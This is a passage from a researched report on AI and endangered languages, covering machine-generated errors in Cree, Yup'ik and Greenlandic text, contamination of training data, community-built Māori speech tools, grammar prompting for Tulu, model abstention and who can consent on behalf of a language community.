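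Neither news report names a learner who picked up false Cree or Ojibwe from one of these books. The adjectives book had three reviews when APTN News looked, and all three called it a scam. McLeod-Shabogesic fears that beginners will try to use what they have learned and end up hurt and discouraged. This has probably happened to somebody, because a beginner can't do what Lewis did in seconds. A reporter would also have trouble finding such a case, since a learner who gives up has no reason to tell anyone.

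### FEMA's translations after Typhoon Merbok

After Typhoon Merbok struck western Alaska in September 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a California company, Accent on Languages, to translate instructions for claiming aid into Iñupiaq and Yugtun, also called Central Yup'ik. About 10,000 people in the region learn Yugtun before English. Julia Jimmie, a translator at the local public radio station, couldn't understand the Yugtun documents, and neither could the speakers of related languages and dialects whom the station consulted.

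KYUK's *Lost in translation* (2023) reports that the linguist Gary Holton found that whoever made FEMA's translated documents had copied whole phrases from the Rubtsova texts, a collection of folklore and language from the Russian Far East published in the Soviet Union in the 1940s. Where FEMA's English had "State News Desk", the translation read "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain". The title of an Associated Press report, *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’* (Thiessen, 2023), quotes another of the phrases. An "Iñupiaq" brochure was in the syllabic script of Inuktitut, a Canadian language, but at least two Inuktitut speakers could not understand it.

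The June 2026 statement by Pine and others lists this case among the harms of AI and calls the text "believed to be AI-translated", but it cites a KYUK report that never mentions AI. A language model can repeat passages it has memorised, but long runs of phrases from one obscure collection look much more like a person copying and pasting. FEMA's documents were also in circulation by October 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November, which makes a chatbot less likely. The Inuktitut brochure could still be machine-translated, because nobody has identified where its text came from.

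FEMA took the documents off its website and hired an Alaskan company. Accent on Languages said it would refund the $5,116 it had received, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Skinny polar bears FEMA aid instructions confound Alaska Natives*, although FEMA had told KYUK that it paid $27,800. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's civil rights office told FEMA that it was investigating because of KYUK's reporting. A federal database showed that FEMA had by then opened nearly $480,000 in other contracts with Accent on Languages since the storm, although it had said in January that the two no longer worked together (KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights investigation* (2023)).

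The failure of a public service is well documented here, but the reports name nobody who missed out on aid because of it. FEMA said the translations had gone to at least two radio stations and two newspapers and were not widely distributed. Tara Sweeney, a former Assistant Secretary of Indian Affairs, said the government was denying people services when they needed them. Successful applicants received about $7,600 on average, so anyone who missed out would have lost a lot.

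AI translation could easily fail in the same way. Tom Kempton, a FEMA spokesperson, thought the documents looked strange from the start, but he couldn't read them, and the agency published them before anyone who could read them intervened.

### Machine-written Wikipedias

On 12 September 2025, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic one. The decision, reproduced in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), describes most of the articles as short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translation programs, and later AI tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. One administrator with academic expertise in Greenlandic had been deleting the machine-made text.

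Machine text clearly contributed to the closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia, but it wasn't the only reason. Only one or two Greenlanders, out of roughly 60,000 speakers, had contributed in two decades, and people in Greenland seemed to dislike the project. An edition with enough active editors could have removed the bad articles. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with some exceptions, but such a rule would do little in an edition with one person to enforce it.

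The committee didn't say what share of the Greenlandic articles were machine-made. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) audited 889 articles in other Wikipedia editions. It flagged articles that were started with Wikipedia's translation tool, created by an account with a name ending in "bot", or recently edited mostly by such accounts. It flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 13.3% of all audited articles and 7% or less in most European editions. A flag doesn't prove that an article contains errors, because editors are supposed to correct the tool's draft translations.

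Bots can also fill an encyclopedia with text that is accurate but nearly worthless as a sample of the language. Lombard is a group of related varieties with about 3.5 million speakers, mostly in northern Italy. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, read 100 Lombard samples from CulturaX, a large training dataset. Only seven were usable text, and the other 93 were boilerplate, almost all of it from bot-written Wikipedia entries about towns and public transport stops. Nearly all the CulturaX sample followed Eastern Lombard spelling, which is rare in the other collections they checked, so a model trained on these datasets would learn Eastern Lombard largely from this boilerplate.

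### How false text gets into the next model

Suppose a website copies the list in which *amisk* means "time". The error can reach later models in five steps.

1. The page goes online, where a crawler copies it.
2. A classifier labels it as Cree, because its words are Cree or look like Cree.
3. Quality filters keep it. They look for faults such as repetition and broken formatting and can't tell whether a translation is right.
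4. A developer trains a model on the result. In English, one bad page would disappear among millions of good ones, but if *amisk* occurs on only 20 genuine pages, a few copies of the list can noticeably change what the model predicts.
5. Someone asks the model for the Cree word for "time" and posts the answer, and the next crawl collects it.

The first three steps certainly happen. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, the Google dataset. They looked for web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatically generated language versions of the same site, ran a second language classifier, and checked hundreds of domains by hand. Of about 144,000 pages, 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources, at least 29.8% were machine-translated, and 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. Excluding the Hebrew and the unsorted remainder, about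 41% of the Yiddish was machine-translated.

Some evidence also supports the fourth step. Katz and colleagues found that general models often write Yiddish that sounds too German or like a poor translation, while the model they trained on cleaner text writes more naturally. Machine-translated training data could explain this, but so could the general models' much greater exposure to German. None of these studies traces a particular false word through every step of the loop.

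The broadest measurement covers web text that predates chatbots. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) sorted 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages into groups that were translations of one another. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations scored on an automatic measure of quality, which suggests machine translation. In the ten languages with the least data, the average translated sentence had versions in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. In a sample of the most widely translated sentences, most came from low-quality English articles on subjects such as tips for new boat owners, which site owners had probably translated in bulk for advertising money.

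Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines generated a large fraction of all web text in the smaller languages, though they could not compute that fraction for the 36 smallest. The pages they studied date from 2017 to 2020. They don't expect the pattern to hold in languages that translation software didn't support, which include most Indigenous languages. Those languages may have avoided earlier machine-generated text because no program could write them, but they have probably lost that protection now that chatbots will attempt nearly any of them.

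Newer data doesn't yet show how much has changed. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a collection of web text, speakers of 23 languages checked an average of 348 documents each and found that the share of "unnatural" text varied widely. But that category includes boilerplate and lists of search terms as well as obvious machine translation, and checkers didn't apply it consistently.

Machine-generated text is hard to filter out. One program that Thompson and colleagues used to match sentences with their translations scored machine translations higher than human ones in all seven language pairs they tested. A filter that looks for machine text may also discard genuine writing because its spelling or wording is unusual.

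### Whether the loop gets worse each time

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that occurs when models train on the output of earlier models. In *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that it most threatens communities with little data. Each generation of models overproduces common patterns and underproduces rare ones. A small language is already a rare pattern in a multilingual model's data, and its unusual words and dialects are rarer still.

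They also argue that machine text makes genuine text less useful. In one theoretical model they cite, cutting a language model's error to a tenth takes ten times as much data if all of it is genuine, but a hundred times as much if 10% is machine-made. A company might be able to find that much more English text, but a community with a thousand pages in its language will not find a hundred thousand.

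That argument rests on theory and on experiments elsewhere, not on measurements in low-resource languages. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the most catastrophic results often come from unrealistic experiments in which each generation's output replaces the genuine data. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which adding machine text to genuine text, rather than replacing it, could avoid collapse. Old web pages mostly stay up, so a gradual narrowing seems more likely than a collapse into gibberish.

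Keeping the genuine text helps a small language less, though, because its speakers add so little new text. Suppose a language has 1,000 genuine pages, and each year speakers write 50 more while websites add 500 machine-made ones. Machine text makes up 32% of the total after one year (500 of 1,550 pages) and 57% after three (1,500 of 2,650). The same 500 pages a year would be a negligible share of the text in English.

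False text can also spread without retraining. *Technohybridism* distinguishes the technical loop from a social one, in which people adopt a machine's wording and pass it on. For example, a learner who believes that *amisk* means "time" may repeat the error in a post. The social loop is strongest where few speakers are around to correct her.

### Voices, signs and the words of the dead

Pine and others report the fear that AI tools will imitate the voices of the dead, but their statement doesn't describe a case in which this happened. Critics have documented that Meta released its speech models without the readers' permission. That is a wrong in itself, but it differs from using a model to fabricate a dead person's speech.

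The FEMA documents misused the words of the dead, apparently without AI. Holton told the Associated Press that the people in the Rubtsova texts were grandparents and great-grandparents who had recorded their words for others to learn from. Someone had then cut up those words to fill a government form. AI could do this faster and make the source much harder to trace by blending the phrases. Holton could identify the folklore because its phrases were intact.

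Imitating a sign language involves imitating a person's face and body as well as their words. Rāhera Turner, who chairs a Māori Deaf-led advisory group in New Zealand, told Dalton-Reedy that she had seen AI-generated signs that looked unnatural and lacked the *wairua* (spirit) of people signing. The board for New Zealand Sign Language says that appearing in public doesn't mean consenting to AI use of one's image or movements. Its chair also worries that signing avatars will take work from Deaf people who teach the language. Turner described signs she had already seen, but the loss of work and the danger to patients and defendants are still predictions.

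### What abstention would have prevented

| Who or what is harmed | Documented | Feared | Would a chatbot's abstention have prevented the documented harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | False Cree and Ojibwe books on sale; at least one buyer misled about what she was getting | Beginners learn false words, pass them on or give up | Perhaps, if every capable model had abstained |
| Public services | FEMA's unintelligible aid documents | AI errors in Deaf people's health care and court cases | No; a contractor supplied the text, probably by copying |
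| The written record | Machine-made text in Wikipedias and training data | Each generation of models writes a narrower or falser version of the language | Mostly no; translation software and simple bots made most of it |
| People whose voices or words others imitate | Speech models released without readers' permission; folklore cut up for FEMA | Synthetic speech in the voices of the dead | No; neither case involved a chatbot |

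The books are the strongest argument for abstention. A seller who knows no Cree needs something to supply the words, and ChatGPT supplied them to Arppe without a warning. It could have abstained selectively, since it got *wapahtam* right but invented much of the rest. But a seller who doesn't care about accuracy would try another chatbot, or run an open model that no company can switch off. Abstention by one company would have made the fraud less convenient, though the fraud might have become unprofitable if all of them had abstained.

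For Wikipedia, the relevant decision was whether to offer translation into Greenlandic at all. The caution that led Google to leave out Cree would have left the Greenlandic administrator with less to delete, but it would not have affected the earlier experimental programs or the bots that fill in a template for each Lombard railway station.

Abstention could matter more in languages that translation software never covered, where chatbots may be the first machines able to produce text in bulk. A threshold that lets a model give single words it can produce reliably, but not a list of a thousand it can't, would prevent much of that text while depriving learners of little. Shops and websites would still have to catch the rest, which they can sometimes do without knowing the language. For example, the ISBN in Thomas Bear's book matched no registered title.

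## What models built on community data have achieved

A chatbot that declines to answer a language learner should ideally refer them to a better resource. Communities and the researchers who work with them have built good speech tools, including a synthetic Māori voice that fluent speakers often mistook for a real person. They have had much less success with chatbots, mostly because training one takes far more text than they have.

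### From a base model to a working tool

Hardly anyone can afford to train a large model from scratch for a small language. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* points out that Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 processors of a type that sells for $25,000 to $30,000 each. At those prices, the hardware costs at least $400 million. Developers of tools for small languages therefore fine-tune a base model that someone else has trained.

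The base model's training data should include the language, or at least its letters. The Waikato team tried T5, a Google model trained only on English, and it couldn't write the macrons that mark long vowels in Māori, so *tāngata* (people) came out as "tngata". A version of T5 trained on 101 languages, including Māori, wrote the macrons correctly.

The developer then has to choose how much of the model to change. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of numbers, called weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a table W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

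W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. LoRA trains only these, which saves a lot of memory but can reduce accuracy somewhat. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a small version of OpenAI's Whisper. With half an hour of speech in one language, the model got 46% of words wrong after LoRA and 42% after full fine-tuning.

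Developers can also shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely. A model with seven billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, though the rounding can make its output slightly worse. The Waikato team could run a 4-bit version of Llama 2 in 5 to 6 gigabytes of graphics memory and train it in 13 to 14, which fits on a high-end gaming card.

Computing can be very cheap. *The TTS-STT Flywheel* (2026) gives a LoRA recipe for fine-tuning Whisper on Indian languages that costs about $13 per language and takes seven hours on one rented processor. It uses roughly 80 to 100 hours of speech per language, and a fifth or more of that is synthetic. Recording and transcribing the rest must have cost far more than the computing.

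Hosting a trained model on the community's own computers keeps recordings and users' questions away from outside companies, but the community then has to pay for and maintain the machines.

Speakers need to check the data as well as the finished tool. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) reports that a Kalenjin speaker confirmed that marks such as "(cs)" and "[pause]" in the transcripts were annotators' notes, not spoken words. A recogniser trained on the uncorrected transcripts could have learned to insert these marks.

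The test recordings should also come from a different source than the training recordings. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) fine-tuned speech models on fifty languages and retested them in four of those languages with different speakers, texts and microphones. Among models that had improved substantially, the median model kept 79% of its gain and the worst kept 33%. A community that tests its speech recogniser only on its own recordings will probably overestimate how well the recogniser works on other recordings.

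### A voice for one dialect

Te Taka Keegan, a Waikato computer scientist, wanted young people to hear computers speak the dialect of his region, Waikato-Maniapoto. He and a master's student, Kingsley Eng, built a synthetic voice for it, as Laurie Winkless describes in IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026).

They recorded one person, the translator and educator Ngaringi Katipa, who consented to the project and was paid. She first read from books, which produced 4.5 hours of recordings. Keegan's brother Peter, an expert in Māori linguistics, then supplied a long list of sentences and words for her to read, including very rare ones. After cleaning the recordings, they had 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech. Developers usually recommend hundreds of hours.

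They made up for some of the missing data by giving the model pronunciation rules. In Māori, *keke* is a cake, *kēkē* is an armpit and *kekē* means "to creak", and "wh" usually sounds like an English "f". A model that receives only letters has to learn these pronunciations from the recordings. Eng used eSpeak NG, an open-source program with a trial set of Māori rules, to turn the text into phonemes, which are symbols for sounds. He and Keegan adapted the rules further. The model trained on phonemes was far better than the one trained on letters. Eng also compared three open-source designs and chose Piper, which gave the best results and can run offline.

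The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. The formula for this measure is

word error rate = (words replaced + words missing + words added) ÷ words in the correct text.

Testers usually run a synthetic voice's output through a speech recogniser and compare the transcript with the original text. Some of the errors they find may be the recogniser's. A low error rate means the words are intelligible, but the voice could still have the wrong accent, so a professional evaluator of Māori also rated the voice's pronunciation, naturalness and expressiveness throughout the project.

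Sixty-eight fluent speakers listened to real and synthetic recordings and correctly identified which was which 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If listeners guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised about 30% of the recordings and guessed correctly on half of the remaining 70%. Some listeners were Katipa's relatives and knew her voice well, so strangers might have done worse.

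The total cost isn't public. According to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), Google paid for the work with a "substantial" unconditional gift. The New Zealand company Catalyst IT donated a year of hosting and computing. Somebody will have to pay for these after that, though a voice that can run on a local machine should be cheap to maintain.

In September 2025, the university expected the voice to be ready in a couple of months. It was ready by May 2026, but Keegan hadn't released it because he was still discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three iwi (tribes). He wants the iwi to be guardians of the voice model. Google has shared less control over the New Zealand voice in its Maps app. Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* names the Māori Language Commission as initial guardian of the Māori lexicon, while the company runs the service.

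### The recogniser that lost a dialect

Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy, and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82%, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. NVIDIA makes the processors and software that Te Hiku used, and it doesn't describe the test. But the broadcaster's own staff report a similar result. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) gives a word error rate of 10%, down from 27% for an early version. Between the two versions, Te Hiku switched to a newer design and increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000.

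Few communities could copy what Te Hiku has done. It has broadcast for more than thirty years, and its platform holds about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, some born in the late 19th century. When it asked the public to read phrases aloud, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and provided over 300 hours of speech. It also owns eight data-centre processors.

Te Hiku's recogniser is hard to compare with commercial ones because the published tests differ. ElevenLabs, which sells transcription, reports error rates on a public set of Māori recordings of 15.6% for its own product and 36.5% for Whisper's large-v3 model. Te Hiku's error rate of 10% is lower than both, but it comes from a test that Te Hiku designed around its own needs. Whisper's error rate is also a reason to doubt the Waikato team's decision, based on a few recordings, that the same version was good enough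 without fine-tuning. The team reports 96% accuracy for Whisper on Māori in their paper's summary, but no experiment in the paper measures this.

A model's error rate can also improve while the model gets worse for the people it is meant to serve. Te Hiku's recogniser used to drop text when a second person started talking, so engineers joined recordings of different speakers and trained a new version on them. The overall error rate fell, but language specialists who read the transcripts noticed that the new version no longer handled northern Māori pronunciation, in which native speakers pronounce "wh" as "h". Earlier versions correctly transcribed the spoken *hakamua* as *whakamua*, "forward". The new one sometimes produced *haka mua*, which Leoni and colleagues call gibberish.

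The new version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence. Te Hiku was willing to release it with that fault, because either word made a grammatical sentence, but not while it misrepresented the speech of the five northern tribes that Te Hiku answers to. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had trained the model to write "h" wherever the sound occurred. They added about 90 hours of Māori with plenty of regional variation and over 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. This fixed the dialect problem and lowered the error rate again.

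Sunaŵi, the wiki on AI and endangered languages, argues that nobody can judge how well data represents a world they don't know firsthand. Northern Māori speakers hired by a foreign company to read its transcripts would presumably notice the same fault, but speakers at Te Hiku could also stop the release.

### Waikato's attempts at a Māori chatbot

Keegan's university had much worse results when it tried to fine-tune models to converse in Māori. Its undated paper calls Llama 3.1 "recently released" and tests no model newer than July 2024, so the work probably ended in the second half of that year. The team mostly used gaming graphics cards with 11 or 24 gigabytes of memory, kept on campus so that no data went overseas.

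A chatbot learns from example questions and answers, and the team had no good set in Māori. They ran about 30% of a well-known English set through Google Translate, even though a native speaker had told them that such translations tended to be poor. They added machine-translated encyclopedia paragraphs about Māori gods and tribes. To get more examples, they treated each sentence in theses written in Māori as a question and the next as its answer.

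A version of Llama 2 trained on this material sometimes replied in English and sometimes got stuck. When asked in Māori about the benefits of school, it repeated the word *momo* until it ran out of space. It also described the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs signed with the British Crown in 1840, as an agreement between the governments of India and Asia. Another model, InternLM2, translated questions into English instead of answering them. When asked in Māori for a prayer to open a meeting, it wrote "send us a prayer for the general meeting". The team suspected that training it on the theses had erased much of its ability to reason.

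The Māori data was scarce and of poor quality, and the base models had little ability in Māori. These were probably bigger problems than the hardware, since a model of similar size, fine-tuned on the original English examples, correctly explained Newton's second law.

The team then stopped training and tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The results were mixed. Asked about an article in Māori, Mistral's NeMo model gave answers that the team considered reasonable. Llama 3.1 was asked what a *korowai*, a type of cloak, is for, and answered *He tiakareti* ("chocolate") instead of saying that it keeps a person warm and is a sign of prestige. The search software may have been partly responsible, because its vocabulary didn't seem to include Māori and it could easily have fetched the wrong passages.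 The paper's summary reports 82% accuracy for NeMo, but the experiments consist of sample answers that nobody scored.

Some Māori texts mark long vowels by doubling them instead of using macrons. The team trained the multilingual version of T5 on the much narrower task of converting doubled vowels to macrons, such as *teenaa* to *tēnā*, and it did this almost perfectly on a small dataset. Training examples were easy to make because a program could replace the macrons in any correctly written text with doubled vowels.

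### Newer open models

Open models have improved a lot since these tests. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, published in November 2026, two small versions of Google's Gemma 4 transcribed Finnish, Gujarati, Lingala and Shona fairly well before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning them on fifty languages made them slightly worse on independent recordings in those four languages. A developer who starts from a model like this should test it before spending money on fine-tuning.

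Small text models also fit on modest hardware. *LLiMba* (2026) adapted a model with three billion weights to Sardinian on a single processor. *An AI-Based Adaptive Learning Platform for Multilingual and Low-Resource Educational Contexts* (2026) fine-tuned a model of the same size for Nigerian Pidgin and stored it at 4 bits per weight. Of the 50 native speakers who were sent a survey, 18 gave valid responses, and they consistently rated the output as understandable. This evidence is encouraging but weak, and the base model had a head start because Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary from English.

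A newer or larger base model isn't always better. *Adapting Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning models for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Two of the four models that best predicted Bashkir text were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Prediction scores are hard to compare between models that split words differently, so the team also read the four models' responses to ten prompts.

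None of these text studies covers Māori. Today's open models would very likely do better on Waikato's questions than Llama 2 did, but good conversations in Māori are still in short supply. Keegan wants to eventually have a separate language model for each iwi, such as Waikato's neighbours the Maniapoto, and each model would have even less text to learn from.

### A grammar in place of training

Tulu has over two million speakers on India's south-west coast but very little text online. Models asked to write it mostly produce Kannada, a larger neighbouring language. In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, Devadiga and Chopra (2026) tried to fix this by putting a grammar in the prompt, without any training.

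Three native speakers helped write the grammar, which covered eight noun cases, pronouns, word order and the full conjugations of 15 common verbs ("to go" alone has 48 forms). The prompt also listed 50 Kannada words to avoid, each with its Tulu equivalent. The table shows how the results changed as the prompt grew.

| Prompt | Replies containing a banned Kannada word | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
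| An instruction to reply in Tulu | 80% | 18% |
| With a basic grammar | 28% | 65% |
| With the banned words | 12% | 67% |
| With a fuller grammar, sample answers and a checklist | 5% | 85% |

The 85% was Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on 100 held-out questions. GPT-4o reached 82% and Llama 3.1 78%. To check that the grammar was responsible, the pair gave Gemini a false one with swapped case endings and wrong verb forms. Its accuracy fell to 38%, so it was following the rules in the prompt.

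The automatic scores are probably somewhat too high. The count of Kannada words covers only the 50 that the prompt bans, so a reply could contain others and still pass. The grammar checker applies the same rules that the prompt gives the model. Human ratings also improved, from 2.0 to 4.0 out of 5, but the three raters had helped write the grammar. They rated fluency only 3.6 because the replies often sounded translated.

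Devadiga and Chopra mention a small model fine-tuned on a limited set of Tulu examples, which scored 76% on grammar and used banned words in 8% of replies. They say the comparison isn't strict, but it suggests that a few days with knowledgeable speakers could help as much as a small training set. Working with speakers may help less for a language without a large relative like Kannada, a case they didn't test.

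The method also has drawbacks for speakers. The model has to process a prompt of about 2,800 tokens with every request. The method works best in a Roman spelling that the pair designed, though speakers may prefer to keep their own scripts. When the pair used Kannada script, 88% of the replies were entirely in Kannada. Putting a grammar in a prompt also leaves the community dependent on a general model, and if a company hosts that model, the company receives the grammar. Devadiga and Chopra put the error rate at about 15% of outputs and advise against using the method in education, which would rule it out for the learner who wants a greeting.

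### Speech, translation and chat compared

| Task | Data | Known costs | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | 5,000 hours at Te Hiku; 10 hours in the Pacific study | Eight data-centre processors at Te Hiku; about $13 of computing per language in *The TTS-STT Flywheel* | 10% of words wrong at Te Hiku; 23% and 51% in two Pacific languages with 10 hours |
| Text to speech | 7 hours 45 minutes of one Māori speaker | An undisclosed gift from Google; donated hosting | 6.78% word error rate; listeners told it from a human 65% of the time |
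| Translation | Matched English and Māori sentences at Waikato | Mostly gaming cards | No score; a sample sentence lost part of its meaning |
| Chat | Machine-translated examples at Waikato; a grammar and 10–15 sample answers for Tulu | Mostly gaming cards at Waikato; about 2,800 extra tokens per request for Tulu | Mostly unusable at Waikato; 85% grammar accuracy and 3.6 out of 5 for fluency in Tulu |

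Speech tools need less data than chatbots because the input largely determines the right output. A recogniser only has to transcribe what someone said, and a speaker of the language can check the transcript by listening. A chatbot also has to supply the content, so it needs data about the world and local customs as well as the language. Katipa's recordings contain about 70,000 words, assuming 150 words a minute. InkubaLM, a small model for several African languages that Tanner and Kerry describe, was trained on 1.9 billion tokens.

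Small amounts of speech data give unpredictable results, however. In one language in the Pacific study, increasing the training data from half an hour to ten hours cut LoRA's error rate from 46% to 23%. In another, the error rate fell only from 88% to 51%, and it rose when the data increased from one hour to two. A recogniser that gets half the words wrong may still help an archivist find a topic in old tapes, but it would be too inaccurate for subtitles.

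The evidence on translation is thinner. Waikato's model translated "Hine and Moana, these kits are yours" into Māori that means roughly "Hine, Moana, these treasures that follow". *WARDEN* (2026) describes a system that transcribes and translates Wardaman, an endangered language of northern Australia, after training on only six hours of data. Tanner and Kerry report that researchers trained models of Nheengatu, a Brazilian language, partly on Bible translations, but found the text often archaic. The researchers classed it as potentially toxic and decided not to use it in any released system unless the community explicitly agreed.

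### Whether community models can abstain

None of these projects reports how often its model correctly declines to answer. Waikato came closest, with retrieval tests in which the prompt told each model to reply "I dont know" if the answer wasn't in the text provided. Of the 42 answers that the paper prints, ten amount to "I don't know". Larger models weren't reliably better at following the instruction. A large version of Llama 3 and the smallest version of Microsoft's Phi-3 each declined two questions out of three.

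These replies can't show whether the models abstained at the right times, because the team didn't record which passages the search software found. One model said it didn't know what a *korowai* is for, although the article contained the answer. If the software had fetched the wrong passage, the model was right to decline. The model that answered "chocolate" should have declined too.

Speech recognisers also tend to produce text even when they cannot transcribe the speech well. Waikato gave one of Meta's models a long recording from a Māori television programme, and it returned a short, garbled transcript that ended in strings of consonants. Te Hiku's early fault, leaving out the second speaker, was in some ways worse because the transcript can look complete. A developer could make a recogniser abstain unless it is fairly sure of the language, but this would fail on short clips. For a two-second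 Māori phrase, about the length of a greeting, Whisper's large-v3 model put a 70% probability on English, then transcribed the phrase almost correctly in Māori.

A synthetic voice will read out any text it receives, including made-up Māori. Its owners could filter its input or review requests, as long as they host it themselves. The Owens Valley Paiute translator described earlier abstains outside its range. It can do this because its designers wrote its vocabulary and know exactly what is in it, whereas nobody knows exactly what a fine-tuned language model has learned.

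Testing for abstention would take little work by the standards of these projects. Te Hiku needed only 60 minutes of recordings to diagnose its problem with changes of speaker. An hour of neighbouring languages, songs and noisy speech would show how often a recogniser writes nonsense instead of abstaining. For a chatbot, speakers could write a hundred questions that the source documents answer and a hundred that they don't, then count how often it abstains on the first set and answers questions in the second.

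## Who can decide for a language, and how the decision would bind a model

At present, the developer decides. It chooses the training text, the languages it tests, and the rules that determine which language a chatbot replies in. A community that wants a say has to settle who speaks for its language, then get its decision applied in a system someone else runs.

### What the developers publish

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for programmers, gives test scores for the Claude models in 15 languages, none of them endangered. On a general knowledge test, Claude Fable 5.2's score in Yoruba was 98.5% of its score in English, and the smaller Haiku 5.5's was 87%. Claude will write in far more than 15 languages. Anthropic says Claude can produce text in "most world languages" that use standard characters, and Claude infers which language to reply in from the conversation unless a programmer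 sets one. The guide contains no rule about consent from language communities. Whether a learner who asks for a greeting gets one depends largely on whether Claude can produce it.

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a public document that *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" and "No topic is off limits" among the 2025 version's guidelines, which are defaults that other instructions can override. Under the guideline on uncertainty, a model would warn the learner about a doubtful greeting, but the one on topics makes no obvious exception for a ceremony that a people keeps private.

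OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how the company adapts ChatGPT to particular countries, often at the request of governments. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. The same notice would suit restrictions set by a community. But OpenAI promises it only for omissions "due to legal requirements", and few language communities can pass a law that binds OpenAI.

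Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has pledged to work towards supporting 1,000 of the world's most spoken languages, according to Global Issues' *Mind your language* (2025). Choosing by number of speakers would leave out most Indigenous languages, although Google has already made an exception for Inuktut.

Meta now asks for some of its data instead of scraping it. Meta's *Announcing the Language Technology Partner Program* (2025) invites partners to contribute at least ten hours of transcribed speech, 200 or more written sentences, and translations. In return, partners get technical workshops, and Meta releases the resulting models to everyone. For Omnilingual ASR, a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, Meta worked with local organisations that recruited and paid native speakers. This is an improvement on using New Testament recordings without the knowledge of the people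 who read them aloud. But The Decoder reports that anyone may use the models commercially. A speaker who agrees to this for her own voice hasn't agreed on behalf of her community.

Microsoft's account of its work on Inuktut comes closest to what Pine asks for in the June 2026 statement. Microsoft's *Giving every language a voice* (2026) describes settling governance and consent with local partners, collecting text and audio that the community approved, and having local reviewers check the output. The community owns the translation memory, a store of sentences that people have already translated. However, this is Microsoft's own description, and the company also calls its approach open source, which Pine accepts only with a community's clear consent.

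None of these companies appears to have published a reply to Pine's ten questions. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation joined a coalition that wants 3.4 billion more people to be able to use AI in their own languages within five years. The coalition promises to share data under open licences and to follow practices that protect "privacy, consent, and data sovereignty" (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). These aims conflict whenever a community wants to limit who uses its data. Neither Meta nor any tribal government is among the 60 signatories, who plan to work out the coalition's governance over the coming year. A secretariat will track what each member has promised (Pollard, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, 2026).

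### Who can speak for a language

Pine asks companies how they check that the speakers they work with have the "mandate and authority" to share or verify what belongs to their community. Communities may find this question hard to answer too. The statement comes from a public corporation set up by the government of British Columbia, an American nonprofit and a researcher at Canada's National Research Council. They know the field well, but none of them could give consent for a particular language.

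| Possible decision-maker | Where its authority comes from | Whom it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tribal government or Indigenous parliament | Its members elect it | Speakers who live elsewhere or aren't enrolled; other peoples who share the language |
| Language council | A law or government gives it the task | Speakers of dialects that differ from the standard |
| Elders | Knowledge, and standing under custom | Younger speakers and learners |
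| Speakers' group, school or broadcaster | It teaches the language or looks after recordings | Everyone who hasn't joined |
| State | It can make binding law | Speakers who are a small minority of its voters, or whom it once punished for using the language |

Fluency alone doesn't give someone the authority to decide for a language. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with public school educators in Hawaiʻi, some of whom teach entirely in Hawaiian. These teachers judged a source partly by who had taught its author. One recalled reading in a Hawaiian-language newspaper that surfing was bad. A company that pays any fluent speaker to approve its output might hire someone who disparages Hawaiian culture in the same way.

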